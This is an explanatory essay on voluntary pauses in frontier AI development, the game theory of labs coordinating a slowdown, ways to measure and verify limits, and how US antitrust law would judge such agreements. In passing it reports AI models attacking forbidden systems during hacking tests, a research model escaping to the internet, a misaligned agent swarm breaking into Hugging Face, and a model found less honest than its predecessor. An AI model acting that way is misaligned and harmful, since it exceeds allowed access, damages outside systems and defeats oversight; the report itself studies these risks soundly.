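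Outsiders can easily tell whether a product is on sale but can't see whether a training run has stopped, so the public has had to take the labs' word for most of these pauses. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, describing it in the past tense. METR's investigation inside the company did not cover OpenAI's response to the attack, so it can't show how completely OpenAI stopped or whether the company was ready to restart.

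Anthropic's current delay should be easier to verify. Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. Pretraining a flagship model takes so much computing power that an evaluator who could see how Anthropic was using its machines could probably tell whether the run had started. An evaluator would find it much harder to judge whether the safety work justified starting in January.

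Outsiders also need to check the assessments that labs rely on to end a pause. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. In its own simulated tests, AISI later found that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than Sol. The two sets of tests differed, so AISI's result doesn't prove that OpenAI's was wrong, but it shows how much a judgement of safety can depend on which tests the lab chooses.

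### Whether voluntary pauses are enough

The labs' record gives some support for relying on voluntary pauses. No court or regulator is known to have ordered any of the steps in the table. OpenAI interrupted its most important work twice in ten weeks and gave up a planned product launch. Anthropic postponed its next flagship around the time it went public, when a delay could easily have unsettled investors.

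Amodei argues that good practices also spread without laws, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In August, Anthropic announced its pause within two weeks of OpenAI's, which fits this idea. But Anthropic had its own break-ins to deal with, so it might have paused anyway.

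The opposing worry is that restraint lasts only while competition allows it. Anthropic's dropped pledge is strong evidence for this, because the company gave competition as a reason. The evidence from the pauses is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their restarts to safety work, not to competition. But a company under commercial pressure would have every reason to give the same explanation, and outsiders had no detailed conditions published in advance to check it against.

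The timing of OpenAI's restarts gives some reason for doubt. On 28 August it resumed its largest run, satisfied that new security requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, one of its research models escaped to the internet. OpenAI had been too confident in its repairs, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it made an honest mistake or was impatient for commercial reasons.

No lab is known to have fallen behind its competitors because of these pauses. The longest planned pause in training is six weeks, far shorter than the extra year or two of study that Amodei considers very valuable. The labs have paused long enough to repair a sandbox, but nobody yet knows whether one would pause alone for a problem that took a year to solve.

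Labs have also had obvious events to respond to. A break-in has victims and creates public pressure to act. A lab that gradually hands more of its research to AI might never face such an event, and each week's progress could look much like the last. A voluntary pause would then depend on executives deciding to stop before anything had visibly gone wrong.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thinks people should judge Anthropic by its actions, not by the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now promises to make binding legislation one of his top priorities. Outsiders will learn more from his January decision on whether to extend the current delay if Anthropic publishes beforehand what progress it needs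 to see.

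## Why a lab wants its rivals to slow down too

A lab that stops for six weeks to repair a sandbox can probably catch up. If it stopped for a year, many of its customers would move to its rivals, which would go on building the kind of model it had been afraid to build. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July 2026 the leaders of American AI were coming to agree that progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, two prisoners each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

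### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs have each built a powerful model, and each must decide whether to hold it back or ship it without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for a lab. They are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the labs do | Payoffs if accidents cost nothing | Payoffs if shipping costs a lab 1.5 in accidents |
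|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 3 each |
| One ships, the other holds | 4 for the shipper, 0 for the holder | 2.5 for the shipper, 0 for the holder |
| Both ship | 2 each | 0.5 each |

Without accident costs, a lab whose rival holds gets 3 by holding and 4 by shipping. If its rival ships, it gets 0 by holding and 2 by shipping. Shipping is better either way, so both labs ship and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding. Promises to hold don't help, because a lab that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. The labs need a binding agreement with a penalty for cheating that exceeds the gain.

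The last column subtracts 1.5 from the payoff of any lab that ships, for what accidents would cost it on average in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. A lab whose rival holds now gets 3 by holding and 2.5 by shipping, so it has no reason to cheat. But if its rival ships, it still does better to ship (0.5) than to hold (0).

How much trust does that take? Let p be the chance, in one lab's estimation, that its rival will hold. Holding is the better choice if

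3p > 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is the same as p > 0.5

If the harm from an accident is c instead of 1.5, the condition becomes p > 2 − c. If c is below 1, no amount of trust is enough and the labs are back in the prisoner's dilemma. If c is between 1 and 2, a lab will hold if it trusts its rival enough, and the trust it needs falls as c rises. If c is above 2, a lab will hold whatever its rival does.

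The size of c matters legally because it determines whether labs need a binding promise to hold back products, and such a promise between rivals is an obvious target for competition law. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need one. Courts don't enforce illegal contracts, so a government would have to permit the agreement or impose the limit itself. When c is between 1 and 2, the labs may need only a reliable way to see what each other is doing, and each can then decide for itself to hold back. That is legally safer, although a court can also treat an informal understanding as an agreement.

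Only costs that fall on the lab count towards c, so a lab that expects to pay for little of the damage could have a c below 1. Stricter liability would raise c and might make restraint possible without any agreement between labs.

Real labs also have several rivals and meet them repeatedly. If a lab has four rivals, each independently 80% likely to hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one lab shipping is enough to remove the benefit of holding for the others, that is less than the 50% needed when c is 1.5. Repetition helps, because a lab that cheats in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. This prospect deters cheating only if the lab expects many more rounds. A lab that thinks self-improving AI could soon put it permanently ahead has much less reason to fear retaliation.

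### From coordinated pausing to common limits

Before the incidents of 2026, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had proposed a way for AI developers to pause together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would then study the capability, take precautions and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. In the loosest version, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In others, the developers agree in advance to pause, a single auditor tests all their models, or the law requires them to stop. Alaga and Schuett already saw competition law as an obstacle.

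Under such a scheme, OpenAI's announcement in August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities could have led its rivals to pause related work. In practice, OpenAI's framework restricted only OpenAI. The company's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), does promise that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. That would end a race between the two labs, but only if OpenAI agreed that the other lab was ahead and trustworthy. The paper also describes concern inside the labs that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny.

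In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that the labs could verify. Within weeks, Felstead (2026) responded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warning that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chief executives and chief scientists were among the signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

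The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare for coordination later, and strongly endorses it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. Export controls had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. The vague wording let people who disagreed about when to slow down sign the same letter, but it also makes a signature poor evidence of what anyone would give up. The request for tools makes most sense if labs would hold back once they could check on one another.

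Amodei went further in September. He was worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
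3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Labs and governments need not take the steps strictly in order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second involves competition law, and Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival labs could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

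Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that Altman had already told employees days earlier that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with several other labs, but that some of them might refuse. Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace AI development because it also covers labs that are unwilling to cooperate.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked for it to slow down, and a leader has an interest in keeping everyone in their current positions. This gives rivals and regulators good reason to want someone other than the leader to set the limits, but it has little bearing on whether limits would make AI safer.

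OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of how well its models predict text and called for common limits that labs would not pass until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring and understanding their models. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Labs would first agree on one limit and its milestone, and later on more. Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and safety research probably won't speed up as much.

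Eight days later, Altman and Brockman added the more general principle that there should be limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman still want labs to compete, since OpenAI believes competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

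A limit on the rate of progress slows every lab all the time. OpenAI's plan would let labs race at full speed until they reached a threshold, then make them wait until they met the safety condition. A trailing lab could use the wait to catch up. That makes the plan easier for followers to accept and harder for the leader, which may be why it matters that OpenAI is willing to publish its own position. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it very difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

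### What the labs could limit

Release dates are the easiest thing to check, but a limit on releases would still let a lab use an unreleased model to build the next one.

The labs could instead agree on when to start training, but outsiders would struggle to verify that they had complied. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's current delay. It still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provides a little verification, but only for labs that sell shares to the public, and it doesn't show whether the original date was realistic.

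Computing power may be easier for an inspector to count, because it needs chips, buildings and electricity. A cap on it would make the largest training runs impossible. But researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same machines. Tenobrus, who works at METR and was writing in a personal capacity, points out that these efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of how AI is speeding up AI research. A lab could obey a fixed cap and still make rapid progress, so the cap would have to fall over time, and someone would have to decide how fast.

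Pachocki proposes limiting capability itself, which he measures by the logarithm of perplexity, where a lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that models below 0.80 improved sharply at hacking and mathematics, and that at around 0.76 they began consistently resolving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

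The differences are small given how much would depend on them. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and 0.76 to about 2.1. A modest measurement error could therefore put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

Comparing labs introduces errors of about that size. Suppose that two models predict a text equally well, each with a total log-loss of 800, but one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. Their scores are

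800 / 1,000 = 0.80 and 800 / 900 ≈ 0.89

The gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it comes entirely from how the labs split the text into tokens. Scoring per character instead of per token would remove this distortion, but the labs would also have to use the same text. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own code, and no comparable figures from its rivals are available. A neutral evaluator could keep a secret text and test every lab's model on it, as long as none of the labs trained on it.

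A harder problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through later stages of training and the shift to models that reason before they answer. A cap on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes this weakness and three others: labs are difficult to compare, perplexity has no direct link to useful tasks, and the lowest possible score is unknown, though small gains near it would mean larger leaps in intelligence.

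No single number can measure the frontier in a way that is comparable across labs, so critics who say that nobody can measure it are partly right. But labs could use several rough measures together and stop when any of them passed its limit. They would sometimes stop too early, and a lab under commercial pressure would dispute the result. Tenobrus isn't sure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. If a limit on perplexity were combined with tests of hacking and research ability, labs would at least find it hard to evade the limits by moving effort between stages of training.

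### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone has to check whether the labs comply with whatever limits they set. Amodei's embedded evaluators would verify that a lab followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. They would be present while the lab was making decisions, whereas an ordinary outside tester gets a model shortly before release and can't tell how the lab made it.

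Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas a lab can withdraw access from an evaluator it has invited. This is one reason to make the access compulsory, as Amodei now proposes.

Evaluators have so far received narrower access than he described. METR and Redwood Research had only six days inside OpenAI for their Hugging Face investigation, though Apollo Research has since received a broader assignment there. In September, Altman backed Amodei's call for embedded evaluators, and six technology companies signed the White House accord, which encourages similar steps across the industry. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with its own evaluators.

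These inspections mostly concern incidents, monitoring and alignment. To enforce a slowdown, an evaluator would also need continuous records of how the lab was using its computers, and permission to tell someone outside the lab if a training run started early. The evaluator would have to be careful about what it told rivals. Confirming that the lab is keeping to the slowdown gives a rival the assurance it needs in the second version of the game. Sharing training schedules and technical plans would reveal much more, and could help the labs coordinate in ways that harm customers.

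Rivals must also trust the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. It also claims that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its report on Hugging Face hardly helped the labs. But an evaluator that depends on a client for $1 billion has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own model should want an evaluator that the other lab neither chose nor paid.

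### Slowing down alone

David Sacks objects that a lab which wants to slow down can simply do so. He is right when c is above 2, because a lab that expected to lose that much from its own accidents would hold even if its rivals shipped. If its executives believe their warnings, critics may reasonably ask why they are still waiting for others.

One reason is that some disasters would also harm labs that did not cause them. In the game, a lab avoids the harm from an accident by holding. Suppose instead that one reckless lab is enough to cause a catastrophe that lowers both labs' payoffs by d. If its rival is certain to ship, a lab gets 2 − d by shipping and −d by holding. It gives up 2 by holding and is no safer, however large d is. Executives can therefore sincerely fear a catastrophe and still see no point in stopping alone. The argument assumes that the rival is certain to ship and that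 the careful lab would add nothing to the danger by shipping too. The second assumption is false for a lab that is ahead of its rivals, because for a few months it is the one creating the danger.

A lab may also want its rivals to slow down because it would lose too much by holding back alone, but the evidence for this is mixed. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Yet Karpf still described Anthropic as the leader in September. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day it announced its latest delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day. For a delay of weeks or a few months, a payoff of 0 looks too low for a lab that holds back alone.

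A longer delay would be different, because some competitors are not slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had endorsed a version of Amodei's proposal in September. Google had not agreed to any limit, so the releases broke no promise. But a lab estimating p, the chance that a rival will hold, should put little weight on the rival's public support for pacing.

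Sacks is therefore right about repairs that take weeks, such as rebuilding a sandbox. His argument is weaker for the year or two of study that Amodei wants, because if only one lab took that time, it would probably no longer be building the most capable models by the end.

### China and open-weight developers

An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

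Amodei thinks that American labs can slow down together without giving up the country's lead, but his own figures suggest a limit to this. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese labs keep their present speed, each month of delay in reaching a given capability shortens that lead by a month, whether the Americans pause or just work more slowly. A delay of one to two years would erase the lead and probably put American labs behind.

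The best reply is that the size of the lead isn't fixed. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power, thanks partly to US export controls on chips, and Amodei wants to keep those controls during any slowdown. If chip shortages slow Chinese labs, or if those labs depend partly on learning from American models, American labs can delay longer without losing their lead. Even if they can't delay for a year, three months might be worthwhile if they use the time well. But export controls make Amodei's third step harder, because they give China grounds to suspect that pacing is meant to keep it behind.

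Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may refuse a common limit, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But a limit at the frontier would not affect these developers until their models reached it, so the leading labs could slow down for a while before open-weight models caught up. After that, the limit would have to cover open-weight developers too. A US law could cover companies in the United States but not those in China.

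That leaves the two governments in much the same position as the two labs. China would also suffer if an AI system got out of control, so it may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but only if it is confident that the Americans are holding back too. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Each government could use it to learn about the other's accidents, but not to check whether the other had slowed down.

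## How competition law would judge an agreement to slow down

The main US law against collusion is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Anyone who challenges a slowdown under section 1 must show that the labs agreed on it and that the agreement was unreasonable. Section 1 therefore doesn't apply to a lab that slows down by itself.

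The Justice Department can sue over an illegal agreement and prosecute the worst cases as crimes. Customers who lost money can sue for three times their loss, and a court can make any one member of the conspiracy pay the whole sum.

### Proving that the labs agreed

Rivals often behave alike without any agreement, which lawyers call parallel conduct. If one petrol station raises its price and the station across the road follows, neither has broken the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each had its own break-ins to deal with, so the pauses alone are weak evidence that they agreed to pause.

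The Supreme Court set the standard for such claims in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The customers had no direct evidence of a deal and relied mostly on the fact that the companies had not entered those territories. They also quoted a chief executive who had said in public that doing so might make a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay out, and a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not just possible. A plaintiff who passes this test can usually demand the defendants' emails and question their executives.

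Courts look for facts beyond similar behaviour, such as conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. The labs say that no lab can sustain a long slowdown unless its rivals slow down too, so if several of them slowed down for a year at the same time, a judge could reasonably suspect that they had given each other some assurance. A lab would need to show that it had its own reasons for slowing down. OpenAI could do that for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled after its own tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor.

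An agreement doesn't have to be secret or written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. Most of the demands soon took effect in several cities. The Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan called for joint action and took part in it. If an essay asked an industry to slow down, and rivals accepted the idea and acted on it, a court could infer an agreement in the same way.

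Under a separate law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a case even over an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled.

The labs could instead ask the government together to impose a slowdown. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has let rivals lobby together for laws, even laws that would damage their competitors. The subscribers who sued four labs in September 2026 don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But the protection covers only the request, not a private deal to slow down while Congress considered it.

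### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", which means they condemn them without examining their effects, because experience shows that such agreements almost always hurt customers. Price fixing is the standard example, and a bare agreement to produce less is another. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling, and the Court refused to consider their argument that they were saving the market from ruinous competition. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification, however compelling, would save a slowdown that a court put in this category.

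Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Many plaintiffs fail at the first step because they can't prove harm to the market as a whole.

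A joint slowdown by the leading labs would make that easier to prove. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, an AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, fears that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to a leader or close. Both are predictions by opponents of a freeze. A freeze that bound only the leaders would let Bellamy's institute catch up, but customers would still lose because the best models would improve more slowly.

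A restriction can escape automatic condemnation if it is ancillary, that is, subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. For example, someone who sells a bakery may promise not to open another one next door, since few buyers would pay full price without that promise. Two labs that set up a shared testing centre could similarly argue that they had to keep new models off the market until the centre had examined them. They could not make this argument if they promised only to train more slowly, because the promise would not support any joint project.

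In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a limit on how many college football games could appear on television. It called limits on price and output "the paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade", but still applied the rule of reason because teams can't play in a league without agreeing on some things. It then struck the limit down. AI labs can build and sell models without each other's help, so they have a weaker claim to be judged under the rule of reason.

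The labs' better argument is that judges have seen many agreements to cut production and raise prices, but none to slow down AI training to prevent an accident. The Court has said in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) and other cases that judges should apply the automatic rule only to kinds of agreement they know well. A lab could therefore hope for a full hearing, though it would then have to show that safety is the kind of benefit a court may count.

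### Whether safety is a defence

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to examine whether this was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the rule of reason doesn't support a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

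The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, which it wrote would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". A lab that defends a slowdown by saying that competition drives everyone to build unsafe models makes much the same argument as the engineers. Good motives don't help either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington stopped taking cases until the city raised their fees. The Court accepted that better pay might improve the defence of poor people, but still held the boycott automatically illegal.

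*Professional Engineers* still allows some cooperation on safety. The engineers lost because they had suppressed price competition and defended this by arguing that competition was dangerous. The Court accepted that some professional rules can help competition, and it noted that other courts had upheld sales restrictions meant to protect the public, provided they did not harm competition. Labs can therefore work together on better safeguards and point to the better products that result, but they can't easily defend an agreement whose whole benefit comes from competing less.

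David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thinks an agreement to prevent a catastrophe can pass this test. The French technology site Clubic reports that he believes such agreements increase output and favour competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs' own statements have put them in a difficult position. He says competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only later at why the companies made it.

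An invented example shows what Lawrence needs to prove. Suppose that without an agreement the labs plan to supply 100 units of AI services over the next few years, with a 10% chance that an early disaster destroys the market. Their average output is then 100 × 0.90 = 90 units. A slowdown cuts planned output to 95 units. If it also lowers the chance of disaster to 2%, average output rises to 95 × 0.98 = 93.1 units. If it lowers the chance only to 8%, average output falls to 95 × 0.92 = 87.4 units. Lawrence therefore needs to show that the agreement would bring the chance of disaster below about 5.3%.

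Customers' loss of five units is certain and visible, but the rest of the calculation depends on two probabilities that nobody has measured, and judges have little reason to accept a cartel's own estimate of them. Bergmayer is therefore probably right about where a court would start. Lawrence's argument requires the restriction to be ancillary to some other joint activity, so it could help labs that delay a release as part of a joint testing programme, but it does much less for labs whose only joint activity is the delay. Bergmayer similarly says that the labs should have emphasised common safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them.

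### Carmakers that agreed not to improve

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. It alleged that the companies had used their programme for sharing patents and research on cleaner engines to make sure that none of them got ahead. In 1961, it said, they had agreed to wait until the 1963 models to fit cars sold outside California with a device that cut engine fumes, although they could have fitted it a year earlier. It also alleged that in 1964 they had agreed to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models, although they could have fitted them to the 1966 models.

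The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything, accepting a court order that barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and restricted what they could tell each other about the technology. No court ruled on the facts, so the case doesn't bind later judges. But it shows that US enforcers have long treated an agreement on the timing of improvements as a restraint of trade, even when nobody fixed a price.

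The European Commission reached a similar conclusion in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about systems that spray a fluid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and reached an understanding that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for holding back technical development.

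The carmakers' offence was promising not to do better than the legal minimum. The Commission raised no concern about their joint work on a standard filler neck for the tanks or their discussions of the fluid's quality.

A slowdown in AI seems to be the reverse of this. The carmakers held back equipment that would have protected people, while the labs would hold back capabilities that might endanger them. Zuckerberg draws a similar distinction, in Clubic's paraphrase, between declining to build better cars and declining to sell faster ones before anyone has made them safe. The carmakers' agreement left the public with less competition and dirtier air, whereas a slowdown would mean less competition but perhaps more safety. That makes the labs' conduct easier to defend morally, and a prosecutor might well choose not to bring a case. Section 1 would still apply, because both agreements stop rivals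 from offering customers a better product.

The distinction can also fail in practice, because a new model is sometimes safer than the one it replaces. On one of OpenAI's own benchmarks, Astra misbehaved far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In such a case, a cap on new models could keep customers on the model that misbehaves more.

Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former second in command of the Antitrust Division, warns that labs that agreed not to deploy safety measures could be accused of quality-fixing, according to Clubic's summary of his view. Quality-fixing means that competitors agree not to improve their products. Labs are unlikely to agree to that openly, but they could drift into it by treating a common standard as a ceiling, as the German carmakers treated the law. If five labs agreed that 60 days of testing was enough and that none of them would do more, they would be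 limiting competition on safety.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

The legal risk depends mainly on how much freedom each lab gives up. The table ranks four agreements that labs could make without any exemption.

| Agreement | What each lab gives up | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Some secrecy | Rule of reason | Low |
| A common safety test | Nothing, if it can still decide what to do with the result | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
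| A shared condition for release | Freedom to sell a model that fails the condition | Probably rule of reason | High |
| A cap on the pace of training | Freedom to improve its models as fast as it can | Possibly automatic illegality | Very high |

**Incident reports.** When OpenAI's agents found a security hole in the Brotli compression tool, every lab that used Brotli had an interest in knowing, and telling them took nothing away from customers. The legal risk comes from other information a report might contain. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes simply gave each other their latest prices on request, and the Supreme Court found that this had kept prices stable. A report on an escape should therefore describe the route the agent took and leave out the model's launch date, its training schedule and the lab's plans for a successor.

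A common test for sandbox escapes would help competition by letting customers compare labs' products. Each lab would still decide for itself whether to delay a model that scored badly. The main risk is that the leading labs would design the test to suit themselves. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against one of them. It accepted that private safety standards can be very useful, but only if the people who write them use objective judgement and keep biased members from taking over. An AI test that only a company with billions of dollars could afford to run would invite a similar complaint from smaller labs.

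**A shared condition for release.** Holland & Knight describes a "capability checkpoint", under which a model that can do something dangerous, such as exploit software on its own, must pass specified alignment checks before further development or release. Labs that agreed to this would be promising each other not to sell models that hadn't passed, which could expose them to a claim of illegal boycott. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let a manufacturer bring such a claim after a trade association refused to approve its gas burner and the utilities in the association refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer said that the association's tests were not objective.

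The labs would have a stronger case if an independent body set the release condition, each lab could meet it in its own time, and any lab were free to do more. Their case would be weaker if nobody knew how to meet the condition. A rule that no lab may release a model until researchers solve alignment, for example, would halt new releases indefinitely. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limits are legally risky because labs might need years to reach the research milestone that would lift them.

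**A cap on the pace of training** comes closest to the agreements that courts condemn automatically, because its purpose is to make models improve more slowly. Amodei suggested limiting the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. A court would probably care less about which of these the labs chose than about that shared purpose. If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the labs would have to explain why slower improvement is good for competition, and *Professional Engineers* rules out the most natural answer. Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by labs that still set their own timetables.

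An agreement to slow down can be expensive to defend even if a court eventually upholds it. Clubic notes that a federal antitrust investigation has no strict deadline and can last for years. The labs might have to hand over millions of pages, and investigators could require them to preserve the devices of several hundred employees. The government's decision to investigate is partly political, but private plaintiffs can sue without its permission, and four already have.

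### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The case began on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent those services' paying subscribers nationwide. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, says the complaint makes a single claim under section 1. The plaintiffs argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are restricting output and quality. They want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

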